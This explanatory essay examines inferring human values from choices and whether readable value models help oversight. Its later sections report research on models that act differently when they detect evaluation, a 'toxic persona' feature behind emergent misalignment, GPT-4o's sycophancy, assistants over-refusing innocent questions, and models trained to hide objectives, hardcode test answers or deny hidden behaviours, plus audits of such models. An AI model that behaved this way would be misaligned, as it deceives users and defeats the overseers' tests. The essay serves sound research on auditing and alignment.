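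π = p(R)

The argument then grants the observer far more than any real dataset could provide, namely perfect knowledge of what the person would choose in every possible situation. The observer's predictions are always right, and the only remaining task is to work out R. But if any planner is possible, then any reward function fits. For the person who judged the medicine cases, the options include these:

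| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| The patient's safety and privacy | Sensibly, with some mistakes |
| Nothing | By a fixed habit that produces these answers |
| To give exactly these answers | Perfectly |
| The patient's harm and exposure | By always picking the option that serves this aim worst |

All four descriptions predict the same choices, but an assistant that tried to give the person what they want would act very differently under each, and under the last it would try to hurt the patient.

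Choosing the simplest explanation hardly helps to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and they point out that strange descriptions of a person are short too. A line or two of code converts a program for the person's choices into the description "wants nothing, and does this". Reversing both the wants and the planner that turns them into choices takes little more than two minus signs.

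They also argue that the sensible description is longer than the strange ones, because it has to record which choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. This is a conjecture, and it is the weakest step in their argument. The sensible description may be long, but so is any program that reproduces a human's behaviour. If people actually pursue goals with imperfect planning, the shortest program for their choices might contain those goals and that planning. Even then, the reversed description would be only slightly longer, which is a small difference to rely on when choosing the wrong description could mean harming someone instead of helping them.

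In a poker game against Bob, Alice has a full house. Only an unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob has been betting as if he holds it. Alice calls his bet, and either of two opposite motives could explain why. Perhaps she wants the money and believes, based on the odds, that she will win. Or perhaps she is in love with Bob, wants him to win, and believes, based on his confidence, that she will lose.

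Armstrong and Mindermann note that the program behind Alice's choice could show whether she wants to win or lose. One version calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. This is an argument for reading a value model as well as testing it, but it holds only if the names of the program's parts accurately describe what those parts do.

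### Assumptions that narrow the options

In everyday life, nobody concludes that a kind person is a cruel one who keeps making mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about one another that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope a small set would be enough for a machine to infer the rest. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give examples such as that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, that this isn't a good thing, and that moral values matter more than matters of taste. They think a complete list would be far too complex to write by hand.

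The Bradley-Terry model already contains one such assumption, that people are more likely to choose the option they value more. This rules out the reversed values. The assumption is reasonable for most choices, but it fails when people repeatedly make the same mistake. If the patient dismisses every reminder because the "dismiss" button is larger than the "taken" button, the model will infer that he dislikes taking his medicine.

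Researchers have studied how much different assumptions about people help an observer infer their values from their choices. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who is still learning how to get what they want, such as a newly diagnosed patient whose early choices may be a poor guide to his values. They prove that an observer can recover such a person's preferences with guarantees under some assumptions about how people improve, but that no such guarantee is possible in other cases. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies which false assumptions about people the standard methods for inferring preferences can tolerate. It concludes that all ambiguity about preferences cannot realistically be removed, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

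Another way to narrow the options is to gather a different kind of evidence. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that this can be necessary. Suppose two worlds would produce the same records, but the right action is different in each. Any method that uses only the records must choose in the same way in both worlds, so in at least one of them it will be wrong at least half the time. More records don't help, but asking the person directly or changing the situation to see how they respond can help.

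The care assistant could present the fifth case or ask what mattered in the first four. People's stated reasons can be incomplete, and a short list of named features can omit the one that matters, but both help rule out some explanations that more choices of the same kind can't.

### Scores that fit the same choices

Some ambiguity remains even when the assumptions about people are correct and the data are unlimited. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions are consistent with each kind of data. They consider the ambiguity harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use.

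The difference in values is often harmless. Doubling every score doesn't change the choices of an assistant that always picks the best option. A model can also add points when the patient enters some situation, such as having spoken to a nurse, and subtract them when he leaves it. With the right adjustment for delay, this changes the scores of individual steps but not which course of action is best.

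It can become harmful when the setting changes. Suppose a person has to decide whether the assistant should phone the daughter, who answers half the time. Otherwise the call goes to voicemail. Two value models score the outcomes in opposite ways, and both give silence a score of 0:

| | Daughter answers | Voicemail | Average when she answers half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 6 | −2 | 2 |
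| Model 2 | −2 | 6 | 2 |

Both models predict an 88% chance that the person will choose to phone, so no record of such decisions can favour either model. Then the daughter gets a new phone and always answers. Model 1 now gives phoning a score of 6 and recommends it, while Model 2 gives it −2 and recommends against it.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the odds of the outcomes differ between the old setting and the new one, a reward function that fits the old choices perfectly could give the affected actions any value. The result holds only if the reward can vary with what happens after an action, as it does here.

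In this example, the problem can be fixed by asking the person to compare the outcomes themselves. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons can in principle determine the score of everything that could happen. This requires people's choices to follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The data must also be unlimited and cover every possible sequence of events, including a single step compared with nothing.

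It is easier to learn how strongly someone prefers an outcome when their choices are inconsistent. If they pick one of two outcomes 88% of the time, the logistic choice formula implies that they value it 2 points more than the other. If they always pick it, their choices show only which outcome they prefer. Real people are unlikely to follow the formula exactly, so the strength of a preference is harder to learn than the theory suggests.

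### What a held-out score can certify

Held-out accuracy is good evidence when a developer wants to forecast the same kind of choices, made by similar people in similar situations. If a care home wants to estimate how many of next month's reports will lead to a phone call, the length model is good enough. The model doesn't account for danger, but that doesn't matter as long as dangerous cases still tend to have longer reports.

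A model's predictions should be tested on each group they describe, because an accurate total can hide errors about the groups. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80% of people prefer an option and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups still predicts the overall figure of 50% correctly. If the groups were patients and their families, a care home that checked only the total would mistake each group's wishes for the other's.

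An accuracy score is much less informative about a value model that will be used to train an assistant, because training changes the cases the model has to judge. The assistant learns to give answers that the model rates highly, including kinds of answer that were rare or absent in the choice data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, therefore concludes that accuracy on held-out comparisons isn't enough, and that a reward model must be reliable on the kinds of answer that training will encourage.

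*Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on familiar data. They disagreed on unfamiliar data, especially when their underlying language models had been pretrained with different random seeds. Assistants trained on one of these reward models came to closely fit its particular preferences, and the reward models tended to disagree more as training went on.

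*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) gives an example of this. When the researchers put most of the weight on harmlessness, their assistants began to refuse innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while a second one, not used in training, penalised them. The problem didn't occur on a dataset of prompts that really were harmful, where refusing and avoiding harm always go together.

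A more accurate reward model reduces the risk. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a low enough error on the test data guarantees that the trained system won't do much worse than the best possible one. But no fixed level of error is low enough in every case, so a developer can't assume that every model above a set accuracy, such as 95%, is safe to train on.

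Developers can instead measure accuracy on the answers that the assistant produces as it changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this for 25,600 answers in each training run and found that the average reward never rose above the assistant's true accuracy. That study had an answer key, but there is none for values, so people would have to keep judging the assistant's new answers.

A model needs new tests when it is used in a new setting. A care assistant that predicted choices well in one home might fail in another where staff write a long report for every missed vitamin. Testing it on a few dozen judgements from the second home could reveal this failure, which held-out accuracy from the first home can't.

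Finally, a prediction score can't show whether the reason an assistant gives for an action is the real one. If the assistant phones the daughter and tells the patient that it did so because he was in danger, either the length model or the risk model could have led to the call.

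## Whether people can check a value model they can read

The patient could ignore the assistant's explanation and ask to see its value model. Suppose the model is a weighted sum of two features, "risk" and "privacy", but the feature labeled "risk" measures the length of the report. The patient would read both labels, agree that risk and privacy matter, and find nothing to correct.

His check improves the assistant only if the labels are accurate, he understands what the weights do, he notices whatever is wrong, and his correction makes the model better. If each step succeeds 80% of the time when the earlier ones have, the whole check succeeds 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. The 80% is invented, but researchers have tested these steps and found that each one fails fairly often.

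### Labels tested on new examples

A language model labels a component using the examples the component responds to most strongly. In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang and colleagues tested whether these labels also fit examples that were not used to write them. A language model judged how well each new example matched the label, and the researchers calculated the rank correlation between these judgements and the component's responses. A correlation of 1 would mean that the judgements order the examples exactly as the component does, and 0 would mean that the two orders are unrelated.

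| Labelled component | Large public collection | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| SARM's sparse features | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Sparse features from the method of Movva and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Experts, described by the prompts they receive | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Experts, described by their contributions to choices | 0.36 | 0.42 |

The last method is the team's own, and the figures for the two sparse-feature methods come from a single run each, so the ranking may overstate the winner's lead. Even the best labels are only a rough guide. Five human annotators also rated the descriptions and preferred those from the last method, but they judged them against each component's top ten examples, which a description is most likely to fit.

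On the large collection, removing an expert changed the model's choice in only 1.3% of the pairs selected to represent that expert, even less often than on Reddit. Wang and colleagues accept that their measures can't show that a description is complete, because nobody knows the true structure of the preferences.

### What a feature misses

A label written from a feature's strongest examples gives no information about the examples that don't activate the feature. A feature labeled "requests for privacy" might respond to "keep this between us" but not to "don't tell my daughter". Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such gaps in a million-feature autoencoder trained on a small Gemma language model. For each feature, they collected 15 text snippets that activate it, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new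 ones also activated the feature.

Most of the 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test did well, but 82 responded to half or fewer of the new snippets, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. To check whether the snippets were at fault, the researchers mixed some that had failed to activate a feature with genuine examples and showed them to people who didn't know which were which. People judged 79% of the failed snippets and 83% of the genuine ones indistinguishable from the feature's own examples.

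About 6% of the features that looked easy to interpret had a serious gap. The rate for all features could be higher, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79% of their original sample, mostly features that were too rare or stopped responding when the text was shortened. Autoencoders with more features had lower average sensitivity.

One known cause is that a specific feature can take over from a general one. A "maths" feature may stay inactive on a text about algebra because an "algebra" feature activates instead. In a care assistant, a "danger" feature could be inactive in the insulin case because a "diabetes" feature had replaced it. If the patient raised the weight on danger, the insulin decision wouldn't change, and he couldn't have predicted that from the label.

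### Features that disappear on retraining

A developer who retrains an autoencoder may not get the same features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as recovered only if it closely matched a reference feature in both what activates it and what it contributes to the output.

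One common type of autoencoder recovered 2% of its features with 5 million tokens and 29% with 50 million. An older type recovered 28% and 47%. The smaller runs were already close to the reference on several standard tests, such as how well the autoencoder reconstructs the language model's internal numbers, so those scores alone would not show a developer how much the features differed. In one moderately similar pair, the small run's label was about cancer and other medical topics, while the reference label was about mathematical expressions and code.

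This experiment varied the amount of data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of chance. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points also learned substantially different features. More reassuringly, they also cite a finding that the unstable features carry little predictive information and together capture much the same information each time. The labels may therefore accurately describe one of many ways to divide up that information. That is tolerable for someone studying the model as a whole, but a patient who corrected the weight on a feature last month may find that the feature no longer exists if the autoencoder has since been retrained.

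### Understanding what the weights do

Even perfect labels have to be understood, and researchers have two good ways to measure whether they are. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, used both. One asks people to rank the features by importance and compares every pair in their ranking with the truth:

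score = pairs found in both rankings / pairs found in either

Suppose the assistant's true order is risk, privacy, report length, but the patient thinks it is privacy, risk, report length. Each ranking contains three ordered pairs. The rankings share two of these pairs and contain four different pairs in all, so he scores 0.5.

The other measure asks people to act as the model would want:

score = 1 − (best possible reward − reward the person earned) / (best possible reward − worst possible reward)

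If the best route through a maze earns 6 points, the worst earns −4 and the person's route earns 3, the score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. A person can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) analysed four such measures and found that they fell into two groups. One group measures whether a person knows the features and weights, and the other measures whether they know what behaviour follows from them.

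In the main experiment, 51 people had to cross a five-by-five grid in which each square carried a reward between −1 and 1. They didn't see the rewards. They saw a simplified map that grouped the squares into between one and eight regions. The program that drew the maps looked for the grouping Z that maximised

I(Y; Z) − β × I(X; Z)

where I(Y; Z) is how much information the map keeps about the rewards, and I(X; Z) is how much it keeps about the individual squares. A larger β gives a simpler map. The researchers also drew deliberately bad maps, such as ones made of vertical strips, so that they could vary accuracy and complexity separately.

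People understood less when the map was less accurate, with correlations between −0.63 and −0.97 depending on the grid and the measure. They also reported a higher workload with more complex maps. That correlation was 0.53 on a grid with randomly placed rewards, but only 0.23 on a grid where the rewards changed smoothly, which could be chance. In a second experiment, 47 people collected coloured samples. More accurate explanations again helped them rank the features, but didn't reliably help them choose a good route. Sanneman and colleagues point out that the explanations in this experiment were harder to take in visually.

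A simplified value model is therefore easier to read partly because it leaves out things the reader needs. A full model is also risky, because readers may misunderstand it. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that as a reward function gained features, people understood it less well and had to work harder. Showing people the reward function directly still worked well at every level of complexity, and grouping the features reduced the workload when there were many.

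Adding more kinds of explanation has mixed effects too. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, showed 124 people an AI system playing a simple strategy game. Each person saw heat maps of what had influenced the system, bars that split its expected reward into types such as damage to enemies, both, or neither. Only the people who saw both described the system significantly better than those who saw neither. But the people who saw both also reported a disproportionately high mental load, and in some situations they were worse than every other group at predicting the system's next move.

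### Noticing a mistake

Someone who understands a model perfectly may still overlook its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of two or eight features. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so any difference between the groups' answers had to come from how the model was presented.

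People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they were not better at correcting its mistake on an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's prediction was far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. People who could see the weights gave estimates closer to this prediction than people who couldn't. The apartment was invented and had no true price. A second experiment, with prices typical of the whole United States, gave the same result.

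The researchers suspected that the weights were distracting people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants guessed every price before seeing the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the weights did them no significant harm, but it again made the other participants less likely to correct the model.

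The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and nobody had asked them to look for faults in the model. A professional auditor would presumably be more suspicious, but the patient is more like the participants, since he would mostly see his value model while making some other decision. The two remedies would suit him too. The assistant could ask what he would do before revealing its own choice, and it could flag unusual cases, such as a two-line report of a very high risk.

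### What people know about their own reasons

People who check a model of their values usually compare it with their own idea of why they choose as they do. In 1977, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that such ideas are often wrong. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, almost all denied that it had affected their choice.

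In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of expected answers doubled from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the word pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

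If a value model correctly listed the length of the report as an influence on the patient's choices, he might well deny it just as sincerely and delete the entry.

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but added that their own predictions about what would influence people were mostly wrong too. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) called Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, but found no research programme that had continued its experiments. The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study misunderstand what introspection is supposed to report on.

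The strongest evidence that people can accurately report how they weigh attributes comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed in nine attributes, such as a home's size and traffic noise. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated weights from the choices and compared them with the reported weights. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Leaving out people who had used only one attribute lowered these correlations only slightly.

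Other people, paid for accuracy, studied a participant's choices and tried to infer the weights. They did worse than the participants, which suggests that the participants weren't just inferring the weights from their own behaviour. The participants were also more accurate than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.

Differences between the tasks may explain why the two sets of results seem to conflict. Morris and colleagues gave people a list of attributes and asked about each one, while the shoppers had to identify an influence that few people would consider a reason. People may be able to judge the weights on a sensible list of features but not what the list has left out. The patient would then be a useful check on "risk" and "privacy", but a poor source of evidence about report length.

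Morris and colleagues also found that a full weighted sum best described the choices of only 40% of participants. The rest used shortcuts, such as deciding by a single attribute, and they reported their shortcuts much less accurately than their weights. A person could therefore approve every weight in a value model even if the model combines those weights in a way the person never does.

### Whether the correction helps

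*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) expresses the usual hope that someone who can see the gaps in a robot's understanding will teach it faster. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) goes further by having the robot identify the gap. In its user study, the robot either showed how it planned to move or explained which part of the task it didn't understand, and the person then guided its arm to demonstrate that part. This spares people from having to notice problems themselves, but only problems that the robot's own uncertainty reveals, so an assistant that has confidently mistaken length for danger wouldn't ask. The spoken explanation also wasn't clearly easier to use, since people tended to report slightly less work when the robot only showed its plan.

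Evidence on whether people's corrections improve value models is mixed. In experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, people's edits improved predictions about moral dilemmas, but the size of the gain depended on how much influence the program gave the edits.

A correction can be right even if it lowers predictive accuracy. If the patient's choices depend on report length, deleting that feature will make the model worse at predicting them. He may still be right to delete it, because he doesn't want a nurse's writing style to affect whether his daughter is phoned. An experiment that scores corrections only by predictive accuracy would count this one as a failure. To tell it apart from a real mistake, researchers would have to point out that report length influenced his choices and ask him to reconsider the affected cases.

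### False confidence

A check that often misses errors can do harm if people trust it too much. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) warned that their methods for inspecting reward models could create "a false sense of security", because the methods can reveal problems but aren't guaranteed to.

Passing an audit can be weak evidence that a value model is sound. Suppose 20 of every 100 value models have a serious error, and an audit catches 40% of these errors with no false alarms. It finds 8 of the flawed models and passes the other 12 along with the 80 sound ones. So 12 of the 92 models that pass, or 13%, are still flawed, compared with 20% before the audit.

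Some evidence suggests that readable models encourage this mistake. In the first apartment experiment, people were slightly more confident in the two-feature model with visible weights than in the eight-feature model with hidden ones, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, although the predictions were the same. The second experiment found no significant difference in confidence, and people did not follow the readable model more closely in either experiment. The film viewers are a clearer case because they had helped to write the corrected summary they preferred, which predicted no better.

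### What an unreliable audit can still find

In the same calculation, the audit also caught eight flawed models, which matters most if no prediction score would have revealed their flaws. An auditor who finds an error can confirm it with a new case, so the finding doesn't depend on the audit's reliability.

Michaud and colleagues, for example, trained a neural network to reward a simulated agent for reaching a goal square, which appeared at random in one of two corners. On ordinary moves, the network's output closely matched the true reward. But a map of which pixels influenced the output showed that the network made almost no use of the image before each move, which the true rule needs to locate the goal. The researchers guessed that the network was giving a reward whenever no goal was visible, since the agent covers the goal when it arrives. They tested this with handmade images. The network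 gave the full reward when the goal was deleted and almost none when there were two goals, even if the agent had reached one of them.

No test on ordinary moves could have revealed this rule. An agent trained on it might learn to destroy the goal, if the game allowed that, and would then earn nothing. But the same experiment shows that an audit can also flag errors that matter little. In a version of the game with two goals, the network's rewards were badly wrong, yet agents trained on them did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward.

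That network wasn't a readable model, so the example supports inspection more than legibility. The apartment study is better evidence for legibility. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew which apartment their model would misprice because they could read the $350,000 weight on bathrooms, and they say this kind of debugging would have been harder with an opaque model. The same weights distracted participants from the error, but the participants were trying to estimate a price, while the researchers were looking for a failure and could invent cases.

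To show that reading a value model helps people find and correct its errors, researchers would have to plant known errors in some models and leave others intact, as they have done in contests between teams auditing a trained language model. All the models would need similar held-out accuracy. One group of auditors would get the readable model. Another would get the same amount of time and could test the model on any case, but couldn't see inside it. The auditors with the readable model would have to find more of the planted errors without raising more false alarms, and their corrections would have to improve decisions on new cases that those errors affect. None of the studies of readers described here made that comparison.

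## When an opaque value model blocks oversight

People who read a value model often miss what is wrong with it, so a developer might reasonably choose a dense model that predicts better. The argument against this choice rests on a narrow claim, which is that some errors will do harm unless somebody finds them inside the model first. It has four premises:

1. The value model will meet cases unlike its tests, or a developer will train another system to maximise its score.
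2. Behavioural tests, which examine only what a model does, cover only some of those cases.
3. Some errors show in the grounds for a model's decisions before they show in the decisions.
4. An overseer who saw such an error could act on it.

All four premises hold for the care assistant that judges danger by the length of a report. It may later be used in a home where staff write brief reports, and its tests contain few short reports of grave danger. A developer who saw the reliance on length before the first missed call could replace that feature. But each premise can also be false, which makes reading the model less useful.

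### New cases and incomplete tests

A model used for one narrow task in stable conditions, such as deciding which reports a care home nurse reads first, may never encounter an unfamiliar case. If the home rechecks the model's accuracy every month, inspecting how the model works would add little. A monthly accuracy check isn't enough for a model whose scores will be used to train an assistant, because training changes the answers the model has to judge.

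Tests can cover every possible case if there are only a few. MedEthEx, the early medical adviser, had only 18 possible cases, so a doctor could check all of its answers in an afternoon. An assistant that reads free text can receive too many different inputs for anyone to check them all.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that passing a finite set of tests can't identify a system's values if the system may respond to signs of a test. A pass only narrows the possibilities to a group of hypotheses about its values that give every possible test result the same probability, and these hypotheses can predict different behavior outside the test. As an example, he trained a small language model that complied perfectly when told explicitly that it was being evaluated, but not when the prompt only implied it. The proof also covers systems that depend on test conditions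 by accident rather than through deception, such as a care assistant whose test reports all came from one unusually careful nurse.

Some language models seem to recognise tests. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to turn a model's internal numbers into sentences. One copy of the model describes the numbers, a second copy tries to reconstruct them from the description, and training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, the descriptions mentioned an evaluation in 16% of Claude's transcripts, although Claude never wrote that it suspected one. The figure was below 1% in real conversations. These percentages are useful only for comparison, because the researchers flagged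 a transcript if any of 50 sampled descriptions mentioned a test, a rule they call arbitrary.

Behavioural tests can still catch a lot. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave a person and an automated auditor five models to examine. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic, but not to hide it. The auditors identified all three and flagged neither of the harmless ones. But results can depend heavily on the auditor. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found significant variation between pairs of auditor and target models, and recommends trying several auditors before a study begins.

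### Grounds that give an early warning

The best evidence that errors can appear inside a model before they show in its behavior comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on bad advice in a single field, such as car maintenance. The resulting models also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, one suggested robbing a bank.

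The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model before and after this training. Strengthening one feature, which they named "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the retrained models behave better. With some training data, the feature became more active before the models' answers to 44 test questions showed any misbehaviour. Its activity rose when as little as 5% of the training data was incorrect.

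The researchers found this feature by studying models they already knew were misbehaving, so it gives early warning of a familiar problem but might not reveal a new one. GPT-4o is a dense network, so the experiment also shows that the right tool can sometimes reveal part of why an opaque model behaves as it does.

Other errors are about facts rather than values. If the care assistant mistakes an insulin pen for a vitamin dispenser, it may still weigh risk against privacy correctly, and a person could not find the mistake by studying the weights it gives to each.

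### Whether an overseer can act

Developers can often repair a flaw once they can measure it. Wang and colleagues suppressed the misbehaviour in one retrained model with just 200 examples of good behaviour. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that tried to train away ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The agents' best methods significantly reduced the targeted problems and did better than those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

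All ten problems already had public benchmarks. Someone who finds a new flaw by reading a value model would first have to write a test for it, because without one they couldn't tell whether the repair had worked. They would also need the authority to delay a launch, since OpenAI's experience in April 2025 shows that a warning alone may not be enough.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which many people used through ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

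OpenAI trains its updates with several reward signals, which rate answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. This update changed how the company used feedback, memory and recent data, and it added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

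Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 6 points and a flattering one 4, while the signal from the buttons gives them 2 and 5:

| Weight on the buttons | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| 40% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 4.5 |

Above 40%, training favours flattery, even though each signal's scores for the two answers are unchanged. Someone who tested each signal separately would therefore find no change.

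OpenAI's checks before the launch produced a mostly reassuring picture:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model felt "slightly" off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy |
| Sycophancy evaluation | OpenAI had none in its launch process |

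OpenAI chose to act on the good figures despite the testers' unease. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Engineers changed the model's standing instructions that night and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The company's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The incident clearly shows that training an assistant on a score can produce behaviour that no test covers. It is weaker evidence that somebody needed to read the value model, because a sycophancy test would probably have caught the problem without that. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for a while, so they knew enough to write such a test. But a readable description of what the new signal rewarded could have given them a reason to write it before the launch. OpenAI later derived descriptions of this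 kind, in the form of rubrics, from its reward models.

A readable rubric might also not have stopped the release. Expert testers had noticed a symptom of the problem, but OpenAI overruled them because users liked the update, and it could have dismissed a worrying line in a rubric in the same way. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches because of qualitative warnings, even when user trials look good.

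### An audit for a hidden objective

The updated GPT-4o flattered people openly. In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which tested whether auditors could find an aim that a model had learned to conceal.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, acquired this aim. Researchers first trained it on invented documents about a non-existent Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as liking chocolate in recipes, while others could hurt people, such as not wanting to recommend seeing a doctor. They then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide what it was doing. Auditors had to discover that a single motive, pleasing reward models, explained all the odd behaviour.

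*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model from outside. Only one team lacked that access, which is a very small sample, and the design can't separate the benefit of looking inside the model from the benefit of searching its training data.

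People can't play this game twice, because they remember the answer, so Anthropic repeated it with AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes the first attempt, from July 2025, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran another in 2026:

| Auditors | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Three human teams | Weights and training data | 3 of 3 |
| One human team | Queries only | 0 of 1 |
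| Single AI agent, 2025 | Internal features and training data | 13% |
| Many AI agents with pooled findings, 2025 | Internal features and training data | 42% |
| AI agent, 2026 | Written descriptions of internal numbers, no training data | 12–15% |
| AI agent, 2026 | Other tools, no training data | Under 3% |

The experiments used different auditors and grading rules, so the 13% and the 12–15% aren't comparable. The last two rows are the fairest test of reading the model's internals. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions of its internal numbers, and found one describing the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The descriptions helped agents identify the motive, but didn't help them find significantly more of the individual quirks. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text revealed some of the quirks, including a feature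 for chocolate in recipes, but not the motive.

Even so, agents with written descriptions failed at least 85% of the time. The descriptions also contain false statements at a substantial rate. The researchers check them against other evidence and trust broad themes, especially recurring ones, more than details.

An auditor who has an earlier copy of the model can look for what training changed. *Diff Mining* (2026) does this by comparing the scores the two versions give to possible next words. In an open copy of the hidden-objective model, the words that stood out pointed to at least a third of the 52 invented preferences. They included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in one of the preferences. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that standard auditing techniques had a 0% detection rate on the same kind of model.

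### When outside tests do better

Testing one hidden objective provides limited evidence about auditing. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models. Each was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the agent used only ordinary conversation, at least one guess was correct in 35.5% of runs.

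The most useful tools relied on the target model's inputs and outputs. The best one had a second language model write many varied openings for the target to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that examined the target's internal numbers helped only with the easiest targets, where they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the models trained most effectively against confessing, these tools made the agent perform slightly worse.

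One group of models argued against AI regulation, but only when users asked about specific legislation. On one such model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by conversation and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. Two of the outside tools raised this to 15 of 16. Another model cheated on coding problems by writing in the expected answers. The autoencoder showed features related to programming contests, but the agent failed to guess the behaviour even though it had this good clue.

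AuditBench therefore counts against the idea that auditors always need to look inside a model. But it doesn't measure the value of a readable model, because the agents were interpreting noisy translations of an opaque network, which is much harder than reading a weighted sum of ten named features. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours implanted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely.

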